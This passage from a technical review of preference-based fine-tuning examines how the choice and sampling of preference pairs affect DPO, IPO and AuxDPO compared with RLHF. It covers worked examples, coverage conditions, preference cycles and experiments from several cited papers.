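When all the pairs compare A with C, the best response, B, loses probability and the expected reward falls, even though every label is correct. A smaller $\beta$ makes both drops larger. At $\beta=1$, the same data would cut B's probability from 33% to 9% and the expected reward to 1.85. Comparing only B with C moves the policy in the right direction but much too far, so the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward. RLHF with an accurate reward can't end below the base policy on its own objective, because the base policy is one of the policies it optimizes over.

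### Which pairs lead to RLHF's answer

Balanced pairs brought DPO close to RLHF's solution in the example, and there is a general reason for this. Write $e(y)=r^*(y)-\hat r_\theta(y)$ for the error in the implicit reward. The gradient of the RLHF objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Now suppose DPO draws both responses in each pair from a distribution $\mu$. If the reward gaps are small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line with slope ¼, and the direction of the DPO update is approximately

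$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\mu}\big(e(y),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big).$$

The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under $\pi_\theta$ is always zero, so if $\mu$ is the current policy, the covariance equals the RLHF gradient. With fresh on-policy pairs, DPO approximately follows RLHF's path and stops where RLHF stops, even if the network can't express the true reward.

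This is a stronger argument for sampling than the maximum-likelihood claim that Liu and colleagues made for RSO. With a large $\beta$, the final policy stays close to the base policy, so pairs from the base policy are nearly as good as fresh ones. With a small $\beta$, the final policy moves far from the base policy, and the pairs should come from a distribution close to the final policy. Rejection sampling is meant to supply such pairs. In the example, if a filter of strength 0.5 used the true rewards, the samples it kept would be 87% B, 12% A and 2% C. Most comparisons would then be between A and B, and DPO would settle at $\beta\theta\approx-0.54$.

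Reused data come with no such assurance, because the pair counts depend on which models wrote the responses. The harmful dataset in the example is unlikely to come from sampling a uniform base policy, which would produce all three comparisons equally often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* first assumes that pairs come from the base policy but then lets their counts vary freely, and the failure depends on that variation.

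The approximation becomes less accurate as reward gaps widen. Balanced pairs gave −0.43 because the logistic curve bends noticeably over the gap of 2 between B and C. Using a squared error on the reward gaps instead of the logistic loss would have given exactly −0.5, which is RLHF's solution in the limit of large $\beta$. The argument also assumes true preference rates, but a developer who samples new pairs usually has only a reward model to label them.

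### Correcting the projection with AuxDPO

A developer who has to use an unbalanced dataset could change the loss instead. AuxDPO, the method proposed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, adds a trainable offset $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could also explain every label by themselves and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO imposes the constraint

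$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

Near the base policy, RLHF's solution depends on the reward $r$ only through the average of $r(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The constraint makes the offsets contribute nothing to that average, so adding them to the reward would not change the solution. The minimizer of the AuxDPO loss is then within any chosen tolerance of RLHF's solution for a large enough $\beta$.

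In the example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at the base policy are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the constraint forces A and B to share one offset. Matching the rewards of A and B requires $\beta\theta+\delta=2$ and $-\beta\theta+\delta=3$, which gives $\delta=2.5$ and $\beta\theta=-0.5$. C has its own offset of 1, which makes all three rewards exact. The solution is the same for any mixture of pairs that links the three responses. But if the data contain only comparisons of A with C, the offsets can fit those labels at any value of $\theta$, so AuxDPO does not make up for missing comparisons.

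The version for real datasets has one offset for each response, or $2n$ offsets for $n$ pairs. For a network with $d$ trainable parameters, the constraint becomes $d$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. In full fine-tuning, $d$ is usually much larger than $2n$, so if the gradients are linearly independent, the only exact solution sets every offset to zero, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, AuxDPO replaces the constraint with a penalty calculated on each batch, so the effect of the offsets depends on the strength of that penalty.

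The main experiment with generated answers used Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. The preference pairs rank a correct option above an incorrect one. The table compares training on part of MMLU-Pro with training on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset described earlier. DPOP is a DPO variant that discourages the preferred response's probability from falling.

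| Method | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO also did well on tests of whether a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of such pairs, training Qwen3 0.6B on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy by 8% relative to the base model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. On MMLU-Pro, however, Llama 3.2 1B gained more from training on UltraFeedback with IPO (14.6%) than with AuxDPO (12.5%).

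These gains don't establish that AuxDPO works by correcting the projection, because no experiment varied only the balance of pairs. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO grew in runs that trained only a few parameters, such as those in the last transformer block. This is a better clue, because having fewer trainable parameters makes misspecification worse.

### Responses that no pair contains

Even a network that could express any reward would need data about each response. If judges compare only two of three possible responses, as in the earlier example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the loss does not determine the third one's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made from it by shrinking the probabilities of all the responses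 in the data by a common factor and giving the freed probability to any responses outside the data.

Zeng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the reference policy never produces the third response. A policy that gives that response 90% of the probability can still minimise the DPO loss. RLHF rules that policy out because its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the trouble comes from responses that are merely rare. Song and colleagues (2024), as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* reports, argued that DPO needs *global coverage* to be sure of reaching the optimal policy. The condition is that some finite constant $C$ satisfies

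$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every response and every policy that training could produce. A base policy that gives each response a probability of at least $1/C$ is enough to meet it. The three-response example does so with $C=3$. For a language model, a response of 100 tokens with an average probability of 50% per token has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. The constant would have to be so large that the guarantee would be useless.

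To support their argument, Song and colleagues constructed an implicit reward that is close to the true one but belongs to a policy far from the base policy. To see how this can happen, suppose the base policy writes a particular bad response once in a million times. At $\beta=0.1$, raising that response's implicit reward by 1.6 relative to all the others increases its probability to 90%. Only about two in a million pairs of base-policy samples would contain the response, so the average loss would barely change, but the KL divergence from the base policy would rise from zero to about 12.

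A method that samples from the current policy would draw the bad response in nine samples out of ten, so it could score the response and measure the KL penalty for producing it. Shi and colleagues describe Song and colleagues' result as a separation between the coverage that offline DPO needs and the coverage that online RLHF needs. Online RLHF's advantage comes from sampling during training, and a single round of sampling beforehand does not fully reproduce it.

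Coverage somewhat favours reused data over the other two workarounds, provided that several models wrote the responses, because these may include good answers, or tempting bad ones, that the base policy seldom writes. Base-policy samples cover little beyond the model's usual behaviour. Filtering them narrows coverage further, so a developer who filters has reason to keep some unfiltered or outside pairs as well.

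Global coverage isn't sufficient either. The three-response example satisfies it, but DPO made the best response less likely when nearly all comparisons were between the other two. Coverage ensures the data contain some information about each response, but under misspecification, the amount of data on each pair also matters.

In a simplified analysis, Kim and colleagues also find that one step of DPO raises a response's probability if it wins more often against its opponents in the data than the current implicit reward predicts. A response in no pair receives no update. Their experiments with a language model matched this analysis only for the smallest dataset. After one step on a single pair, the winner became more likely and the loser less likely, but a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many winners became less likely.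 Kim and colleagues suspect that updates for related responses interfered with one another.

### When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry

A group's preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three judges who rank three responses. The first judge's ranking is Z > X > Y, the second's is Y > Z > X, and the third's is X > Y > Z. Two-thirds of them prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. No set of rewards can reproduce that cycle, so DPO can only approximate the group's preferences, and the approximation it learns depends on which pairs it is trained on.

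Chen and colleagues obtain an exact formula for IPO. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and suppose that both responses in a pair come independently from a distribution $\mu$. In the notation used here for the KL penalty, IPO's optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j\mu_j P_{ij}\Big).$$

The sum is the average win rate of response $i$ against responses from the dataset.

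DPO also ranks responses by their average win rates, although it gives them different probabilities. If the policy can take any form, setting the DPO gradient to zero gives, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_j\mu_j\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=\sum_j\mu_j P_{ij}.$$

The left side increases with $\hat r_i$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher implicit reward. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, equal sampling gives each response a win rate of 50%, and neither method moves away from the base policy. If Y makes up 60% of the samples and the other two 20% each, the data favour X, because X beats Y. The win rates are then 57% for X, 50% for Y and 43% for Z.

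A preference cycle has no clear favourite, but even when there is one, DPO can rank another response above it if trained on the wrong pairs. Suppose judges prefer U to V and U to W 55% of the time each, and V to W 95% of the time. U beats each of the others, which makes it a *Condorcet winner* in voting theory. With equal sampling, though, U's average win rate is only 53%, against 63% for V, because V beats W so often. Both DPO and IPO would then give V the highest implicit reward. U would rank first only if W made up less than a ninth of the samples.

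Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank a Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences, but that for each set with such a winner, some distribution does. The distributions in their proof favour responses that people prefer, as RSO's filter would if its reward model were accurate. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside the group, and they prove that a suitable distribution can likewise place all its members above the rest.

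Recovering the whole ranking is harder. For some preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, no sampling distribution that includes every response recovers that order. For others, the choice of distribution can put the best response in any position except last. IPO preserves the order under every sampling distribution when preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that if $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the preference for $i$ over $k$ is at least as strong as either of the other two. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition, but the preferences among U, V and W do not.

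Pairs skewed towards better responses have a cost of their own, because they can make IPO's policy less varied. IPO's log-probability gap between two responses $i$ and $j$, beyond what the reference already gives, is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k\mu_k\,(P_{ik}-P_{jk}).$$

Two good responses both beat a terrible one almost every time, so their win rates differ more when they are compared with other good responses. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −4, and $\beta=0.1$. If 80% of the samples are the worst response and 10% are each of the others, IPO multiplies the odds of the best response over the second-best by 1.7. If 20% are the worst and 40% are each of the others, it multiplies them by 6.5. DPO's optimum is the same in both cases because these preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

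Chen and colleagues show that this happens quite generally when there are a few good responses and a long tail of poor ones. One set of sufficient conditions requires each good response to have a reward at least $8(H/K+e^{-\delta})$ higher than the next, where $H$ of the $K$ responses are good and the tail lies at least $\delta$ below them. With 10 good responses among 10,000 and $\delta=8$, a gap of 0.011 is enough. Under these conditions, moving the samples towards better responses always widens IPO's gaps between the good ones. IPO then favours the best response more strongly, which reduces diversity, and further rounds of training on the policy's own samples can compound the effect. A developer who wants varied output therefore has less reason to combine IPO with rejection-sampled pairs.

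### How quickly training reaches the optimum

Even when the choice of pairs doesn't change the optimum, it can still affect how training reaches it. Shi and colleagues' faster sampler, which adds high-against-low pairs to uniform ones, has two versions. One uses the true reward, which nobody has in practice. The other uses the policy's own implicit reward, which a developer could recalculate as the policy changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove these upper bounds on the error in any implicit reward gap.

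| Steps | Uniform pairs | Mixture using the true reward | Mixture using the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | $0.588^T$ | $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | $0.611^{2^T-1}$ |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The paper constructs a case with three responses and rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 to show that uniform sampling is slower, since an upper bound alone wouldn't prove this. In this case, once the policy is near the optimum, the error from uniform pairs shrinks by at most a roughly constant factor per step.

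These rates assume exact gradients, but real gradients are noisy because each batch contains only some of the pairs. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the noise is small enough, the mixtures quickly reduce the error to at most 14 times the noise level. The version with the implicit reward also has to discard some pairs whose implicit gap has grown too wide. Shi and colleagues don't prove a matching guarantee for uniform pairs, but they also don't prove that uniform pairs do worse under noise.

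The convergence rates can't show whether base-policy or on-policy pairs are better. Sampling uniformly from all possible text would produce gibberish, so Shi and colleagues apply the theory to language models by measuring uniformity relative to a more sensible distribution. Base-policy and on-policy pairs then both count as uniform samples, each relative to a different distribution.

Another of their results does separate them. Let $V$ be a policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty. The current policy's shortfall from the optimum satisfies

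$$V^*-V^\theta\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)\Big].$$

The errors that matter most are therefore between responses from the optimal policy and responses from the current one. Shi and colleagues use this to explain RSO's success, but it supports only half of RSO's design, because RSO draws both responses from an estimate of the optimal policy. At the start of training, the formula suggests pairing a filtered response with an ordinary sample from the base policy. The best-against-random rule is closer to this than RSO is.

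Shi and colleagues tested their ideas by training language models for three rounds, using the same reward model to label the pairs and grade the results. Their practical mixture combines on-policy pairs with pairs whose two responses come from different distributions. One distribution lies between the base policy and the current policy, and the other lies beyond the current policy, in the direction away from the base policy. On Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, models trained on base-policy pairs beat the starting model on 73.3% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for on-policy pairs and 80.7% for the mixture. On a second set of prompts, the rates were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, and the mixture's lead over on-policy pairs was smaller than the variation between the mixture's three runs.

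Kim and colleagues study when high-scoring samples speed up learning. In their simplified model, each prompt has one ideal numerical answer, the policy's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. Pairing the best of $K$ samples with an ordinary sample, instead of pairing two ordinary samples, multiplies the curvature of the loss by $(\eta+1)/2$, where $\eta$ is the average squared distance of the best sample from the policy's mean, measured in squared standard deviations. More curvature generally makes the optimum easier to find.

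Suppose the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the ideal answer and $K$ is large enough for the best sample to land near the ideal. Then $\eta$ is about 9, and the curvature is five times what ordinary pairs give. This takes many hundreds of samples, since fewer than one in 700 falls at least three standard deviations out on the correct side. Once the policy is close to the ideal, the best sample lies near its mean, $\eta$ drops to 0.5 or less, and the curvature is at most 75% of what ordinary pairs give. Selecting the best sample therefore helps most while the policy is poor. Kim and colleagues also claim a stronger gradient, but their result is only an upper bound on its size, which doesn't establish that the gradient is larger.

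They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu model on UltraFeedback after replacing the preferred responses with the best of the model's own samples. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. This gain is modest compared with the fivefold increase in curvature that is possible in the simplified model.

### Do gradients vanish on unlikely responses?

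A different argument for on-policy data is that DPO can't learn from responses the reference policy would almost never write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *P²-DPO* for models that answer questions about images. In their method, the model writes both responses in each pair, one from an enhanced image and the other from a degraded one.

They start from the weight that DPO gives each pair, which falls as the winner's implicit reward rises. That reward has the reference probability in its denominator. They argue that as this probability approaches zero, the implicit reward goes to infinity and the weight to zero. DPO would then ignore the unfamiliar responses it could learn most from.

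The limit holds only if the current policy's probability stays fixed while the reference's shrinks. In standard DPO, the two start out equal, so all implicit rewards are zero and even a pair whose winner has a probability of $10^{-30}$ begins with the usual weight of 0.5. The rest of the gradient does not vanish either. In a policy with a separate logit for each response, the derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is close to 1 for unlikely responses.

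Zhang and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty makes it impossible to learn responses outside the reference policy's range. This is true only of responses with a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax with finite logits never produces. Raising a response's probability from $10^{-30}$ to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 34. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 3.4 units of reward, which is large but finite.

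A weaker version of the claim holds. A pair has lost most of its weight by the time its implicit reward gap reaches 3, which can happen long before the winner becomes common. At $\beta=0.1$, if the winner's rise accounts for that whole gap, its probability has grown by a factor of about $10^{13}$. A response that started at $10^{-30}$ would then have a probability of $10^{-17}$, and the model would still, in practice, never write it. Pairs of very unlikely responses can influence the model's output only through the parameters they share with more likely responses. That is a reason to prefer samples from the base policy, filtered or not, when a reused dataset contains text very unlike the model's own.

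The claim is also stronger when training starts from a model other than the reference. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the preferred responses but keeps the original as the reference, those responses have positive implicit rewards before DPO begins, and many pairs may start with little weight. The remedy from Rafailov and colleagues described earlier avoids this by using the fine-tuned model as the reference too.

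## In experiments, does closeness to the policy matter more than response quality?

Theory gives reasons to train on pairs close to the policy, but it doesn't show how much closeness matters compared with having better responses from another model. In some experiments, models learned little from excellent responses that they would rarely have written themselves, while in others, responses from other models helped more than the model's own samples. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how good the base policy already is and how often the developer draws new samples.

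### The same loss on online and offline pairs

Online training, which samples new pairs from the current policy at every step, often beats training on a fixed dataset. The reason is hard to identify when the two methods also differ in their loss, labels and tuning. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss for both methods and changing only the source of the pairs.

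Tang and colleagues also based offline and online training on the same judgements. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human comparisons to serve as a "golden" preference model, a stand-in for human judges. This model relabelled the pairs in each dataset, and offline training used those labels directly. For online training, they trained a smaller "proxy" preference model on the same labels and used it to pick the winner of each new pair. The proxy and the policies each had 770 million parameters. Online training therefore used new responses but no additional judgements from the golden model.

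The four datasets were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant dialogues, and Chat Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on both responses in every pair, so even the offline pairs resembled the base policy's own writing. That won't be true of many reused datasets.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the base policy because both methods over-optimise. Quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. A comparison after a fixed number of steps might therefore measure one method at its peak and the other well past it. They measured quality as a win rate on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. The opponent was a strong policy that they had trained online against the golden model.

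Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and its win rate was generally higher at a given KL divergence. Its lead was larger on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tuned offline training more, pooling its results over several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, but used a single setting for online training. They did not equalise computation, and online training needs more of it.

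### Replaying the online data in another order

Online training produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset holds, so better coverage might explain its lead. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run (4,000 batches of 32), along with the proxy's labels, and trained a fresh copy of the base policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same batches. Shuffling the pairs changes only their order, leaving the coverage and labels the same.

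On most tasks, the shuffled pairs did little better than the ordinary offline dataset. The exception was Chat Arena, where they came close to online training. In the original order, every batch contains responses the policy might have written at that point in training. After a full shuffle, the average pair comes from a policy about 1,300 steps earlier or later in the run. Early in training, the model sees many comparisons of responses it would hardly ever write, and later it sees many of mistakes it no longer makes.

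Lighter shuffling did no harm, but performance fell markedly once the shuffling passed a certain point. So pairs can be slightly out of date without losing their value.

The comparison between the shuffled and online runs is clean because they shared all their labels. Comparing the shuffled run with the ordinary offline dataset is less clean, because the golden model labelled that dataset while the less accurate proxy labelled the shuffled pairs. Better coverage may have helped the shuffled run, while worse labels may have hurt it.

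The effect of order also depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that fine-tunes the policy only on the winner of each pair. Training on shuffled pairs then did about as well as online training, over the range of KL divergences that these runs reached. A likely reason is that this loss directly raises the winner's probability, which a contrastive loss need not do. In the IPO runs, the winning responses in the preference dataset became less likely, most of all under offline training.

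With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled pairs came closer to online training on two of three tasks, while the ordinary dataset caught up much more slowly. The order of the data may matter less for today's larger models, but increasing model size alone did not remove the advantage of online training.

When used as classifiers on the preference dataset, the policies trained offline identified the preferred response 60% to 70% of the time, while those trained online stayed at about 50% or below. The online policies still wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little to do with win rate. A developer therefore can't choose between two datasets by checking which one the policy learns to classify better.

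### Pairs from a much stronger policy

The gap might also exist because the fixed datasets contain mediocre responses. Tang and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from the online policy after 4,000 steps, when it was far better than the base policy. They labelled these pairs with the golden model and trained the base policy on them for 20,000 steps. The base policy improved slightly, but its win rate stayed low.

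They made two more datasets using a checkpoint from step 800 of the online run, and again labelled them with the golden model.

| Who wrote the two responses | Responses close to the base policy | Contrast between the responses | Result for the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original dataset's sources | Both, approximately | Ordinary | Good |
| Base policy and step 800 | One | Large | Good |
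| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Large | Poor |
| Step 4,000 twice | Neither | Small | Poor |

The two datasets that worked had at least one response close to the base policy. High quality was not enough, and nor was a large contrast. Neither of the two working datasets was clearly better than the other on every task.

The coverage problem offers a more specific explanation. Suppose the base policy gives rambling answers, and online training teaches it to answer directly within the first 800 steps. Two responses from step 4,000 are then both direct, and so are a response from step 800 and one from step 4,000. The labels on these pairs reflect finer differences between direct answers, and no pair shows that a direct answer beats a rambling one. A pair with one response from the base policy does show this. Tang and colleagues did not check whether the pairs lacked such comparisons, so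 this explanation is a conjecture.

Tang and colleagues say existing theory does not predict the failure, because they read IPO's optimum as an improvement on the policy that generated the data. The theory supports a slightly weaker prediction. If online IPO has converged, its final policy is already the optimum for pairs drawn from itself, so training the base policy on those pairs, with full coverage, similar labels and the same regularisation, should produce roughly the same strong policy. The result fell far short of that too. They attribute this to the assumption of full coverage failing, since the strong policy's samples effectively cover only a small part of the possible responses.

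### When good responses are rare under the base policy

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the base policy.

In their simplest test, Tajwar and colleagues used one-token prompts, ten-token responses and a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The reward was the ten tokens' average score, and training used its exact value. The base policy seldom chose the highest-scoring tokens in one version of the test and often chose them in the other. The researchers trained the policy to imitate the best of its own samples and varied how often they drew new ones. For a fixed total number of samples, small, frequent batches worked better in both versions, but large batches hurt performance much less when the highest-scoring tokens were already common.

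To see why, suppose the base policy picks the best token 20% of the time at each of the ten positions. It then produces the best response about once in ten million samples, so a single round of sampling will almost certainly miss it. The round will still contain some responses with the best token at four or five positions. If training on those raises the rate to 60%, the best response appears in 0.6% of the next samples. A base policy that starts at 80% already produces it 11% of the time, so further rounds add little.

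Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models on artificial preferences about length, so they could check the true reward throughout. The training methods that sampled new responses still relied on a reward model learned from the preference pairs.

| Task | What the reward favours | How common under the base policy | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Short responses | Rare | Similar to the base policy's output | Faster learning |
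| Mode Length | Responses near the average length | Common | Similar to the base policy's output | Little or none |
| Skew Length | Short responses | Rare | Mostly cut short, with 5% ordinary samples | Faster learning, with wider gaps |

In their main runs, Tajwar and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew between 64 and 256 responses at a time. Each update used 64, so a response was never more than three updates old. Even these short delays slowed learning, whereas light shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The two results may be compatible, because Tajwar and colleagues measured progress per update, while Tang and colleagues measured quality at a given distance from the base policy. Slightly stale samples could slow learning without lowering quality at a given distance.

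Using each sample several times did less harm. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Imitating the best samples worked better with two updates than with one, but more reuse than that reduced performance. Tajwar and colleagues think PPO was less affected by reuse because it stops learning from a sample once the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

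They also compared ordinary DPO with an on-policy version that sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them with the learned reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. The on-policy version learned faster and ended with a better policy on Min Length and Skew Length, but not on Mode Length. Skew Length is the most informative of the three here, because its dataset already consisted mostly of short responses, which earn high reward. Ordinary DPO clearly beat imitation of the preferred responses on this task, and on-policy DPO did better still, so fresh sampling helped even when the dataset was full of good responses.

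Fresh samples also helped with general instructions. Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a simulated preference benchmark, using two other methods that learn from the policy's own samples. Both methods achieved a higher true reward when the samples were fresher. The length tasks, however, are an easy case for gradual improvement, because a policy can always produce a response slightly shorter than its usual ones. There may be no similar series of small steps toward solving a hard mathematical problem.

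### When better preferred responses matter more

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the responses in a fixed dataset. For each prompt, they collected five responses from various models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked them from best to worst. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

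| Preferred response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, improving the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. Pan and colleagues' other results are less regular, although they write that every benchmark improved with the quality of the preferred response. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 79.3% to 78.6% between low and medium quality before rising to 80.4%.

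A better preferred response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. With the gap roughly constant, raising the reward of the preferred responses by 2.2 points increased the win rate by 8.7 points in one comparison, and raising it by 3.0 increased the win rate by 7.1 in another. With identical preferred responses, widening the gap by 1.6 reward points increased the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 increased the win rate by 0.8. Per reward point, better preferred responses raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while a wider gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9.

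Pan and colleagues also tested a half-online version of DPO, with a fixed preferred response and a rejected one sampled from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to ½, and the average gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

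The second expectation is zero, as in the earlier comparison with RLHF. The remaining terms are the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and a small correction that keeps the policy near the reference.

The experiment agreed with this calculation. On the UltraFeedback prompts, ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses reached 36.5%, half-online DPO reached 37.6%, and fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8%. Imitating the best responses therefore gave nearly all the improvement over the SFT model's 12.7%. This suggests a condition on Pan and colleagues' conclusion. The quality of the preferred responses matters most when they are better than the model's own and the model can gain by copying them. When they are worse, as in some of the delta-learning experiments, the model has to learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

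Pan and colleagues also did not hold closeness to the policy constant while they varied quality. Their best evidence on closeness is an experiment in which adding 10% on-policy data produced a gain of 4.9 points when the preferred responses were good. The on-policy responses were the rejected ones, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that one response close to the base policy is enough. The gain was nearly as large as the 5.6 points from replacing high-quality preferred responses with the best ones. However, adding the on-policy data also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7.

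### Models that learned less from their own samples

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reused responses with the model's own on the same prompts. One dataset contained UltraFeedback's existing pairs, and the other contained two responses from the model to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both datasets, so different labellers cannot explain a difference in results.

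Sun and colleagues call the model's own samples on-policy, but they drew them all before the training round began. Their first round therefore directly compares reusing data with labelling samples from the base policy once. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the base policy's response to one from UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO on UltraFeedback | DPO on own samples | Own response preferred |
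|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT version | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback, and the other three models became slightly worse after training on their own samples. With only 805 test prompts, changes of a point or two could be chance, but the differences for Llama and Zephyr are too large to be chance.

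Zephyr's results changed in the second round. After a first round on UltraFeedback, it gained 12.5 points from new samples of its own and only 3.0 from another round on UltraFeedback. The comparison is a little unfair to UltraFeedback, because the second round apparently reused the same pairs. Zephyr reached 33.3% by training on UltraFeedback and then on its own samples, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own samples. Llama did best with two rounds on its own samples, reaching 44.5%.

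Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In "preference injection", the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse responses. In "preference fine-tuning", it already writes reasonable responses and benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested the idea by training Zephyr on samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's preferred responses but less diverse. Used first, these samples added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Used after a round of training on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6.

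Quality alone can't explain the first of those results, since the better responses helped less. But "diversity" may be the wrong word for what UltraFeedback supplied. Sun and colleagues measured it by how much the model's probabilities for the two responses in a pair differed, which is closer to contrast within pairs than to variety across the dataset. UltraFeedback pairs responses from different models, while both responses in each Llama pair came from Llama.

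The second-round results also give some support to the idea that closeness matters. Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own new samples and 8.6 from Llama's, although Llama had the higher win rate at that point. But this advantage appears only with the length correction. Without it, the two versions of Zephyr had almost identical win rates of about 37%.

The number of sampling rounds may explain why Tajwar and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They found on-policy sampling most useful when the base policy seldom writes good responses, which describes Phi-2 better than Llama. They drew new samples throughout training, so each improvement made slightly better responses available for the next update. Sun and colleagues drew samples once per round, and a weak model's first samples contain few responses worth preferring. A weak base policy therefore favours continual sampling over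 a single round.

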